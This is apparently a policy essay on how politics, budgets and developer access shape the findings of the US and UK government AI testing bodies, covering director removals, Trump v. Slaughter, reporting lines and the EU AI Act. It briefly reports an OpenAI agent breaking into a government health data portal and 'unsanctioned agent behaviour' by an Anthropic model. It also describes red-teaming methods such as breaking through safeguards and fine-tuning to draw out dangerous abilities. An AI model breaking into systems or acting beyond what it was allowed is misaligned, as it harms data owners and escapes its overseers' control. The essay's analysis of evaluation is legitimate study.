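The center's name changed again in autumn 2026, this time with hardly any change to its tasks. On September 29 President Trump signed an order, published on the White House's page *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites and reports. The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, does not mention the center. But by October 12 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the center's new name, so the order probably prompted the change.

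NIST published almost the same task list for the center as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". One small difference is that the center now works on standards with "NIST staff", where the earlier list named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The center also kept producing some guidance. NIST lists a document from the renamed center on preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems.

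The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so it did not change what the center could test. Agencies have to use the new wording only in "non-statutory documents", because the president can't change a definition in an act without Congress. His science adviser has 60 days to propose a statutory definition for Congress to consider. If the center's tasks were listed in statute, the president would need Congress to change those too.

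The center's work can change while its published list of tasks stays the same. CNA reported that the center plays a role in the administration's framework for testing advanced systems before deployment, but the list still describes voluntary agreements with developers. If the government uses the center's findings to decide which models may go on sale, the center's job has grown beyond its official description.

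### Promoting an industry and testing it

A national purpose becomes a problem for an evaluator when an accurate finding would set back one of its other tasks. Suppose the US center tested a new American model and found that it gave novices serious help with a biological weapon. Its testing mandate would require a frank assessment. But European officials could cite that assessment to support stricter rules for American models, and the center is also supposed to guard against burdensome foreign rules. Its staff could ease the conflict without falsifying anything, for example by sending the result only to other agencies or by stressing that the developer had switched the safeguards off for the test.

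Assessments of Chinese models create much less of this tension. A report that a Chinese model has weak safeguards serves security and also helps American companies compete with it. Outsiders can learn little from such reports, however accurate, about how the center would treat an unfavorable finding on an American model.

British ministers at first kept promotional work in the host ministry and out of the institute. When the Frontier AI Taskforce became the institute in 2023, testing and safety research moved to the new body. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that the ministry's policy staff kept the search for new uses of AI in public services and the effort to strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. The 2025 renaming blurred this division. The government promised in its announcement, reproduced by the trade association ADS in *UK AI Security Institute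 established*, that a revitalised institute would help to "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake". An alarming finding would count against the institute if officials judged it by public confidence.

On the same day, the government announced a growth agreement with Anthropic, and it put both pieces of news in one press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The agreement belonged to a government unit for building up domestic AI, which is separate from the institute. But the minister responsible for the tests of Anthropic's models was now also the company's partner. Khlaaf argued that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships", which this kind of arrangement makes difficult.

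Burnham's reorganisation brought the tension into the centre of government, where the Cabinet Office took over the institute along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. The Cabinet Office also shares control of a £500 million fund that invests in British AI companies such as Isomorphic Labs, according to Raconteur. Isomorphic is a sister company of Google DeepMind, whose models the institute tests. In September 2026 the government made Jade Leung both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to its AI Taskforce, which drives its AI strategy (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The adviser post could give the institute's leadership a stake in that strategy.

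Kyle and Carson would argue that promotion and testing support each other, because customers will not trust AI for long if the government hides its dangers. That may well be true over ten years and dozens of models, but the two can conflict in the short term, which is what matters to a minister who is three days away from announcing a large investment by a developer.

### What drafting can do

Legislators can reduce these pressures when they write the mandate. One way is to list every task the evaluator may perform, so that a minister who wants to add promotional work has to amend the law. The American list is looser because it gives only examples of the "demonstrable risks" the center should focus on, and it does not define "demonstrable". An official could leave out loss of control on the ground that nobody had demonstrated it, although tests are one of the main ways to demonstrate it.

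A completely closed list of subjects would go out of date. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that at the end of November 2026 Burnham announced that the institute would publish details on new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered its expertise to other countries. Both may be sensible jobs for the institute, and a closed list written in 2023 might have ruled them out. A better clause would name the subjects the evaluator must test, let ministers add others, and require an amendment to remove a subject or to add the promotion of AI. If such a clause had included bias in 2025, Kyle would have needed a bill to remove it. His government had a large majority and would probably have passed the bill, but he would have had to defend the cut in debate.

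A duty to report makes it harder for the evaluator to quietly neglect a subject on its list. An act could require the evaluator to tell the legislature twice a year which models it had tested and for which risks, and which listed subjects it had not examined and why. The evaluator could do this without disclosing dangerous details. The wording matters because the UK Supreme Court read "will not normally" in the Scotland Act as a description of political practice. A court would find it much harder to read "shall report by June 30" that way.

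Neither device stops a minister from interfering with the result of a particular test. To prevent that, the act would need to bar ministers from directing the evaluator's methods and conclusions. Ministers could still ask the evaluator to examine a subject, as an elected government should be able to, but they could not tell it to use an easier test, choose a more flattering comparison or call a risk "low" when the testers had written "moderate".

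The clause would cover informal pressure, such as an aide's comments on a draft, only if it applied to requests as well as orders and required the evaluator to record any it received. Staff who failed to record one would be breaking a legal duty of their own. A minister could still choose the director while complying with the clause.

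## How policymakers control the director, the reporting line and the budget

A policymaker can influence a finding without asking anyone to change it. The evaluation body's director decides which tests to run and approves the report. The director's superiors set deadlines and may read drafts. Whoever sets the budget determines how thoroughly staff can test a model. Staff who understand this may adjust their work before anyone complains.

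### Choosing and removing the director

The US center had three heads between April and July 2026. The White House removed the first, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Formally, he resigned, but MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, says the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The company and the administration were in open conflict at the time. In February, the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

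Chris Fall took over later in April. He had been advising the deputy commerce secretary and had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. A department official indicated that everyone had understood the appointment as interim from the outset, according to Bennet's (2026) *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. If so, his resignation was less disruptive than it appeared, but the only director since April chosen for the long term served four days.

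Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has been acting director since Fall left. In July the Commerce Department said it could name a permanent director within weeks. The post was still vacant on November 8, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, almost 16 weeks after news of Fall's resignation.

A long vacancy can affect findings even if the acting director is scrupulous. As acting director, Raman has to protect the rest of NIST, which depends on the same commerce secretary, so a fight over one AI report could do him more harm than it would do a director with no other job. He also has less time to read the report. A permanent director who wanted to refuse a White House request would have a clear claim to speak for the center. Nobody has reported that Raman softened a finding.

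Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, would have been in charge of testing Anthropic's models, so the White House could defend his removal as a way to protect the center from developers' influence. The conflict of interest was a legitimate concern, but the center could have handled it by keeping him out of decisions about Anthropic. The UK institute's technical chief came from OpenAI and kept her post. Some officials felt that Burns's removal stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

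Limiting who can become director can affect an evaluation body's later findings. Many people who know how to test advanced models have worked for a developer. If having worked at a company in dispute with the president disqualifies a candidate, the remaining candidates will come disproportionately from companies on good terms with him. The next director could be honest and capable and still be more inclined to trust those companies' explanations.

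### What American law allows after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress could try to protect the director by setting a fixed term and letting the president dismiss the director only for cause. In June 2026 the Supreme Court made it much harder for Congress to limit dismissal in this way.

The dispute over such rules goes back a century. In *Myers v. United States* (1926) the Supreme Court held that the president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, because officials who carry out the laws act on his behalf. Nine years later it made an exception in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without giving any of the reasons the law required. The court ruled against him because the commission's work was mostly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", meaning closer to that of a court or legislature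 than that of a ministry.

Congress used this exception to protect the members of many multimember commissions. The court later narrowed it, and in *Seila Law* (2020) refused to extend it to an agency with a single head. If Congress made the US center a separate agency under one director, that ruling alone would make it hard to protect the director from dismissal.

President Trump fired two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, which was not a permitted reason for removal. ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a wider campaign to replace perceived liberal leaders of independent agencies with loyalists. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled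 what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone exercising it for him. The FTC exercised that power because it made binding rules, decided cases and sued companies.

A government AI evaluator that only tests models by agreement and reports its findings does none of these things. In the ruling, Roberts wrote that an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" need not fall under the rule, and that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions. He also contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A testing body that reported to Congress could therefore reasonably argue that its director can keep protection from dismissal.

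The argument for a director whom the president cannot fire is weaker for the present center, because it sits inside the Commerce Department, signs agreements on the government's behalf and has a role in the administration's testing framework. A draft bill that Transformer describes would weaken the argument further. It would have the center run a licensing system for the private auditors of AI companies, and licensing looks much more like executive power than testing does. Congress may therefore have to choose between an evaluator with authority over companies and one whose director the president cannot fire.

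Congress may have another way to protect the center's director from dismissal. The director ranks below the head of NIST and so may count as an "inferior officer", an official with limited executive authority who works under a more senior one. Earlier cases allowed Congress to restrict the dismissal of some inferior officers. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* did not explicitly address such officers but may have called those cases into question. Even before *Slaughter*, the exception covered only officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority, and someone who runs a testing center has at least some administrative authority.

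On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a center founded in 2023 lacks. According to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, the court ruled narrowly that the administration had failed to let Lisa Cook argue her case. Where protection from dismissal survives, a president can't remove an official immediately, because he has to state a reason and hear the official's response.

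Fixed terms remain lawful if the president can cut them short. Roberts cited James Madison's 1789 proposal that the comptroller of the Treasury serve a term of years "unless sooner removed by the President". A five-year term of this kind wouldn't have kept Burns in the job, but his early departure would have been an exception to the term set in law. Renewable terms also give a director who hopes for a second one a reason to avoid trouble as the first runs out. A non-renewable term removes that incentive.

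Congress can also require the Senate's consent to each appointment, which the Congressional Research Service suggests could influence whom the president picks. A president who fired the director would need the Senate's approval for a permanent successor, as with the chair of the Federal Reserve. But confirmations take time, and an acting director could run the center in the meantime, as Raman has been doing. The research service also mentions quorum rules, which stop a commission from acting when it has too few members. These could backfire at an evaluator, because a president who disliked its reports could leave seats empty until it could no longer publish any.

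None of these rules applies when a director resigns on request, as Burns did, though legal protection would have given him grounds to refuse. No constitutional bar of this kind prevents the British Parliament from protecting the director of the UK institute by an ordinary act.

### The new reporting line to the White House

On October 12, 2026, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the US center to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the center six months earlier.

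The account comes from two unnamed sources, a White House official who described the planned move and a senior Commerce Department official who described Lutnick's invitation. The names of the three officials are not public. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment.

The Associated Press' November account of informal reporting to a White House office also relies on unnamed sources, the two former officials. The article does not name the office, so it may describe the October plan, a looser version of it or a separate arrangement. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

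Based on the two reports, the center's leaders probably now answer at least partly to the White House. The reports do not show that anyone there has altered a finding, and none of the critics the Associated Press describes cites an example.

White House officials were giving the center instructions well before October, though the evidence for this also comes from unnamed people. In May, according to Hindustan Times, they told it to remove an announcement of its agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI while they completed an executive order. In June, Cairncross and others told it to stop issuing public reports. These instructions affected what the public could read, but no one has shown that they changed the testers' conclusions.

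A change of supervisor can also affect the conclusions. Suppose the testers want another three weeks to find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack without help. A supervisor at NIST might ask whether the extra tests would improve the measurement, while one at the White House might ask for whatever is ready before a presidential announcement that week. The testers would then accurately report that they had found no such ability, and the supervisor would have influenced that conclusion by cutting the tests short, without editing the report.

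Having several supervisors makes this kind of influence harder to trace. Cairncross has pushed to give security more weight in model evaluation, and some administration officials resented his growing role, according to Hindustan Times. On October 4, Trump added a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other officials. They report to the president and his chief of staff, and Trump said the force would help keep America ahead in AI, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. If Raman, Kratsios and Cairncross all comment on a draft, a tester may not know which comments are advice and which are orders. But rival supervisors could also protect the testers, since each might object if another tried to distort a result.

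### The British dual roles

The UK institute is also close to the head of government. Jade Leung helped lead its testing as chief technology officer while also advising the prime minister. According to Transformer, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025.

These arrangements differ from the American one in two respects. First, Leung's two posts are public, so a reader who thinks they conflict can say so and judge the institute's reports accordingly, whereas an informal reporting line gives outsiders much less to go on. Second, an adviser brings the evaluator's knowledge to the prime minister, while a supervisor in the White House can decide what the evaluator works on. The interim director had left his post at GCHQ, so his background does not amount to control by the agency, although he may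 share its attitude to secrecy.

Advising the prime minister could still influence Leung's judgement. She may know what the prime minister hopes to announce before her colleagues finish testing the model involved, and she could soften a judgement without noticing, though nothing published suggests that she has. The institute's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 also made the two countries' arrangements more alike, because ministers at the centre of government now supervise the institute as well as listen to it.

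### How a small budget produces reassuring findings

Published figures for the US center's budget range from $10 million to $15 million a year, and comparisons put the UK institute's budget at almost six to about eight times as much. These figures are consistent because the higher US figure includes a loan. Congress provides $10 million a year, and the center also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology. Transformer adds $5 million a year for the loan, for a total of about $15 million. The UK institute's £66 million is worth roughly $86 million at $1.30 to the pound.

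| Measure of the US center's budget | US center, per year | UK institute, per year | UK budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from Congress only | $10 million | about $86 million | 8.6 |
| With half of the two-year loan | $15 million | about $86 million | 5.7 |

The Associated Press uses the lower figure for the American center's budget and puts it at about one-eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer uses the higher figure and says the institute has almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff. A loan is also a less secure source of money than an appropriation. If the center has to repay the whole loan, the repayment will equal a full year's appropriation from Congress.

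A tight budget can make a finding more reassuring with no dishonesty by anyone. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2 percent of attempts. If the testers can afford n attempts, and each has the same independent chance of success, the probability that they see at least one success is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

The probability of seeing the model succeed at least once is about 33 percent with 20 attempts and about 98 percent with 200. So the team with less money would usually report no successes, while the team with more would almost always report at least one. A careful report would state the number of attempts, but a minister who quotes the report may leave that number out.

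The US center's budget has been $10 million for three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At a House hearing in July 2026, Kratsios agreed that it needed more, because people who can test AI models can easily earn more in the private sector. Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would authorise $20 million a year for the center, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee and then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer gives a different reason why the bill stayed at $20 million. A House procedural rule bars committees from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, and that ceiling was then $20 million. Even if the bill passed, Congress would still have to provide the money.

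Kratsios's support also shows how the budget and the reporting line can reinforce each other. The center needs allies in the White House to get more money, and Kratsios, one of its most useful allies, would also be one of its supervisors. If he asked for a gentler summary, the director would have to consider whether refusing might reduce the funding for next year's salaries. Nothing suggests that he has made such a request.

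Multi-year funding reduces this pressure by making budget decisions less frequent. A director has most reason to avoid annoying policymakers in the months before they set the budget. If findings arrive evenly over time, half of them fall within six months of the next decision under an annual budget, compared with a tenth under a five-year budget. Multi-year funding also lets staff join for several years without worrying that the money for their posts will run out.

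How well a multi-year budget protects an evaluator depends on who can take the money back. The US Congress can appropriate money that remains available for several years, and would have to pass another law to cancel it. British spending plans usually cover several years, but they set totals for whole ministries, so ministers can often move money from one team to another. A multi-year budget for the UK institute would protect it only if ministers could not spend the money elsewhere. The right amount is also hard to set in advance. If testing a new generation of models costs three times as much as expected, a five-year budget could leave the evaluator short of money for years, or force it to ask ministers for more.

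### The case for and against closeness

The best argument for moving the center closer to the White House is that accurate, independent reports are of little use if they don't affect the government's decisions, and the center seems to have had little influence when it was further away. Before the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, Fall had reportedly received a briefing on their capabilities, and the center seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline, according to Transformer. But Transformer found little sign that the tests affected the decision, which it attributes to a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. The Commerce Department was among the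 named participants but the center was not, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

Closeness to policymakers could also improve the reports. To judge whether a model would help a hostile state attack a power grid, testers need to know what that state can already do, and much of this information is secret. Reporting directly to the White House might also save time, since a warning that has to pass through NIST and the Commerce Department could arrive after a model's launch. A White House official told The Information that the move was planned because of coordination problems with the department.

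The center already had ways to use secrets, though, which weakens the argument about them. It tests in classified settings and convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the government who regularly give it feedback, as NIST announced in May. Both were in place while the center's officials still worked inside NIST.

Testers who are close to policymakers may censor themselves in ways that even they find hard to detect. They often have to choose between two defensible descriptions of a result. If they know that the first reader is a presidential aide who has praised the company involved, they may pick the milder description every time and sincerely believe it is more accurate. An outsider comparing the report with the data would find no error, because either description is defensible.

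The center's place in government may also affect which risks it studies. A supervisor responsible for cybersecurity will naturally ask for more tests of hacking than of discrimination. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration was framing model safety as a matter of national security that needs executive discretion and secrecy. He thinks this overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

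There is little sign so far that closeness has brought the US center influence. If Lutnick did invite Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage it around April, the White House was already partly managing the center when the administration passed over its work in June and July. The center had also lost its right to publish by then. Supporters of the move could reply that co-management was not close enough, and that this is why the White House wanted the three officials nearby. That may be true, but the same facts would also fit a White House more interested in controlling the center than in listening to it.

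### Whether closeness explains the UK institute's influence

The UK institute is the obvious example for people who favour close ties to government. Transformer finds that it appears to have more influence across government than the US center. The institute contributes to regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its leaders have close links to the prime minister and the intelligence services. This does not establish that the links produce the influence.

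The UK institute's influence on developers seems to come more simply from the skill of its testers. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found, and none from the US center. CEPA, a think tank whose article on the institute was written by a Google-sponsored fellow, says that the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before release. The British prime minister could not have ordered an American company to fix them, but OpenAI had its own reasons to act once skilled testers had shown it the problem.

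The dates also make closeness less likely to be the main explanation. The work on GPT-5 came before the former GCHQ official became interim director and almost a year before the institute moved to the Cabinet Office. The institute had been testing models since its first year, when it was still part of the science ministry.

Herbie Bradley told CEPA that the institute, which he helped to set up, succeeded because of early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent. He has an interest in a flattering account, but his list is plausible. Political will tied the institute closely to government, since a prime minister created and funded it, while freedom to operate required some distance. Together, these two reasons suggest that a testing body benefits from a powerful sponsor who then leaves the testers alone.

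Close ties to the prime minister and GCHQ probably help the UK institute inside government. A minister is more likely to act on a warning from someone the prime minister already trusts, and the cyber agency may share more with a colleague from GCHQ. But the UK institute is also much better funded and better staffed than the US center, which was less close to its head of government for most of its existence, and two countries are too few to separate these effects. An institute with the same ties but a budget of $10 million a year might have found far fewer vulnerabilities to report to the prime minister.

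The case for keeping an evaluation body close to policymakers mainly concerns what happens once it has a finding, while the case against mainly concerns the work before that. A government could accept both arguments by giving the director a right to brief the prime minister or president directly, while keeping that leader's aides away from the choice of tests and from drafts. The informal American arrangement, as reported, includes no such boundary. The British dual role makes one hard to maintain because the same person works on both sides of it.

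### Protection for staff who object

If a supervisor asks for a softer finding, a tester may be the only person who can expose the request. The Associated Press' sources had left government but insisted on anonymity to avoid repercussions for people still at the center. This suggests that people who know the center think speaking openly is risky, though it doesn't prove that anyone threatened the staff.

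In the United States, the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 protects most federal employees who disclose attempts to distort or suppress research or technical information. They must reasonably believe that the distortion or suppression breaks the law, for example, or creates a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A tester who saw an aide delete a result about a biological weapon would have a strong claim. A tester who was told to write "moderate" where she preferred "high" would have a weaker one, because her supervisor could call it an ordinary disagreement between experts, and if she chose the milder word herself to avoid trouble, she would have nothing to report.

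*Slaughter* has also made the legal position of ordinary civil servants less certain. The ruling concerned senior officials, but the Congressional Research Service says it may also affect civil service tenure protections. The dissenting justices asked what would happen to civil servants who exercise some executive power, and the majority did not answer.

Secrecy weakens the protection in both countries. The American act does not cover employees who give classified information to the press, although they can take it to certain official watchdogs. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 lets workers bring a claim if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger to health or safety, but not if the disclosure is a crime, as it may be under the Official Secrets Act. As more testing moves into classified settings, staff will have fewer people they can safely tell.

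Unlike most civil servants, AI testers can easily find better-paid work, so threats to their jobs are less frightening. If several of them resigned publicly, it would embarrass a minister. But the people most willing to resign over a softened finding would then not be there to object to the next one. Testers could object without resigning if they had the right to attach a signed dissent to the evaluator's file, which a legislative committee with the necessary clearance could read.

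## How evaluators depend on developers for models, money and staff

An evaluator can test a model before release only if the developer hands it over, even if policymakers have given the evaluator a generous budget and a well-protected director. Developers also employ most of the people who know how to test models and supply some of the computing power that outside testers use.

### What testers need from a developer

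Testers learn fairly little about what a model could do for an attacker by using it as a customer would. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute's testers try to draw out a model's full abilities by rewording prompts, attaching software tools, breaking through safeguards and fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a particular kind of task. Developers usually keep their best models on computers they control, so testers can do little of this to an unreleased model without the developer's help.

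| What the evaluator asks for | What it allows | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The model before release | The developer can fix a dangerous flaw before customers find it | The finding arrives when people are already using the model |
| A version without safeguards | Testers see the model's underlying abilities | A refusal looks like a lack of ability |
| Permission to fine-tune | Testers can imitate a skilled attacker with time and money | The finding understates what the model can do |
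| Several weeks | Experts can work with the model in depth | Testers have to rely on automated scores |
| Internal documents and staff | Testers learn about known failures and how the company trained the model | Testers search in the wrong places |

Time limits can weaken a finding as much as missing documents do. The institute described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. The standard tier adds manual work and some expert red-teaming, and takes another week or two. The most intensive tier can include studies with human participants and last several weeks. A worrying result in one tier triggers the next, so a full investigation could take more than a month. A developer that allows only ten days limits the institute mostly to automated tests, and the institute has low confidence that these capture a model's most advanced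 abilities.

A cyberattack test from late 2026 shows what an evaluator can learn when a model's safeguards are off. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke through the simulated network of a fictional research company. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. The institute called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", even though the models ran without their usual safeguards.

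Developers can share far more than a model when they want to. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can get source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with engineers and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. A government evaluator could reasonably ask for the same. Every extra copy of a model or document increases the risk of theft, and developers may object for that reason, but *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends that security concerns should not impede tests that are critical to safety.

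### How the next test affects the present report

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. A developer can benefit from this without threatening anyone. Suppose a tester could defend calling a risk either "high" or "moderate", and the company will have another model ready in three months. Losing access to that model would leave the evaluator unable to test a possibly more dangerous system, while the milder word seems to do almost no harm. Even a tester who cares only about public safety might choose "moderate". The tester will face the same choice in the next report, because another model will follow that one too.

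A developer annoyed by a report can also allow the next test on worse terms and give a technical reason for each restriction. The evaluator would still appear to have access.

Government secrecy makes even a developer's outright refusal to share a model hard to detect. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, now Britain's AI minister, answered a parliamentary question on whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had from Google DeepMind. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records his reply that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested. The government may have good reasons for this, such as protecting a company's launch plans, but turning the institute away does not hurt a developer's reputation if nobody knows. After each release, the government could publish whether the developer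 had provided the model and how many days the testers had with it, without revealing any results.

Developers do have reasons to keep cooperating. Skilled testers find flaws that a company would otherwise discover after launch, and a company that refuses testing looks worse if its rivals accept. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. But the institute's bargaining position may weaken as private evaluators gain deeper access, because a company that can show customers a report from METR loses less by turning away a government tester.

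It is harder to tell how much this leverage changes findings. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that the US center's evaluations "are not independent of industry influence", citing its voluntary agreements with developers. The agreements do give companies a means of influence, but she gives no example of a company softening a finding. The British cyber report is some evidence against such influence, because the institute published alarming results about OpenAI's models while still depending on OpenAI for access to its next ones. But those results were about technical skill, which a company can advertise even when it is dangerous. A company would be much less happy with a report that its model's safeguards had failed.

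### The British loss of access in autumn 2026

The UK institute lost early access to an important Anthropic model in September 2026, apparently without any dispute over its findings. In July, after the US restricted exports of Anthropic's models, the House of Commons science committee had warned that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technologies, according to MLex. The same month, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

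Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote about the missing model in a September letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He said Anthropic had "made clear" that no organisation outside the United States had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He also said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and Mint quotes him praising the institute's "trusted relationships" with developers. The published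 extracts don't criticise Anthropic. They may reflect his view, but he would also have had good reason to write this way if he hoped to test Anthropic's next model.

On September 7, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, also complained to de Zoete that the committee had waited almost two months for the institute to confirm a meeting, and that the date it eventually offered fell when members were away. The delay was unwise, because Members of Parliament could be useful allies for a public body when a developer turns it away.

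The reason for the lost access became clearer on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked for an American review of new models before British testers saw them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Sean Cairncross heads that office, and the commerce secretary had reportedly invited him to co-manage the US center. If both reports are right, one White House official helped run the American evaluator and decide when its British counterpart could start work.

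A senior American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model", but the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier. Both can be true if American officials had finished with Astra first, but nobody has published the dates. The security concern was also plausible. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that, the day before Politico's report, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal.

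Anthropic said it had given the new model only to American organisations. That restriction explains its decision much better than retaliation for the institute's recent blog post about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by the earlier Mythos 5 model. But a developer that did want to punish an evaluator could use such a restriction as a pretext, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that Washington had reversed its request, so developers could again share unreleased models with the institute. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* adds that the change followed lobbying by Narayan. The next day, in a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including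 Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It was longer for Mythos 5.1, which had been out for 41 days when Narayan spoke. He did not say whether the institute had received it. The Indian Express notes that he did not name every model under evaluation, and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The one model he named came from Google, which the reported request had not mentioned.

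News reports also disagree about how firm the American position was. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the administration had "blocked" access for testers outside the United States, while most others describe a request. A request is easier to reverse, but it leaves no order for a British minister or a developer to challenge in court. After the June export restrictions, the companies also had reason to treat the request as more than advice.

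### When a foreign government closes the door

An evaluator on good terms with a developer can still lose access if the developer's government objects. Security researchers have begun to treat this as a lasting problem. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, observes that people now routinely call AI models "capabilities", the word armed forces use for weapons and equipment. Governments do not usually let foreign officials inspect weapons and equipment at will.

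The Ada Lovelace Institute has called for a British law compelling developers to hand over their models, but this would only partly solve the problem. If the American government forbade Anthropic to share a model and the British government required it to, the company would have to break one country's law, and its headquarters, staff and computers are mostly in America. Britain could respond by banning the model from its market, but British customers would then lose it too. Sending British testers to California might not help either. Business Standard reports that the American government had earlier barred Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

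An agreement between the two governments would address the actual obstacle, though either side could leave it. Narayan seemed to accept this on October 12, when he said a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how permanent any outcome is. In his speech that day, reported in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, he described control over such technology as a question of "democratic power".

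The institute could also do more work that needs no early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest research on ways to verify what AI systems do and to trace the actions of AI agents. They also want continued support for Inspect, the institute's free testing software, which other national institutes already use. This work would keep the institute useful if access were interrupted again, but the institute could not use it to tell ministers what an unreleased model can do.

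### The EU's power to demand a model

The European Union can legally require developers to give it access to their models. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model (one that can perform many kinds of task) if the company's documents do not show whether it is obeying the act, or if the office wants to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole. The Commission can demand to use the company's interface, the source code or other technical means, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

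A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

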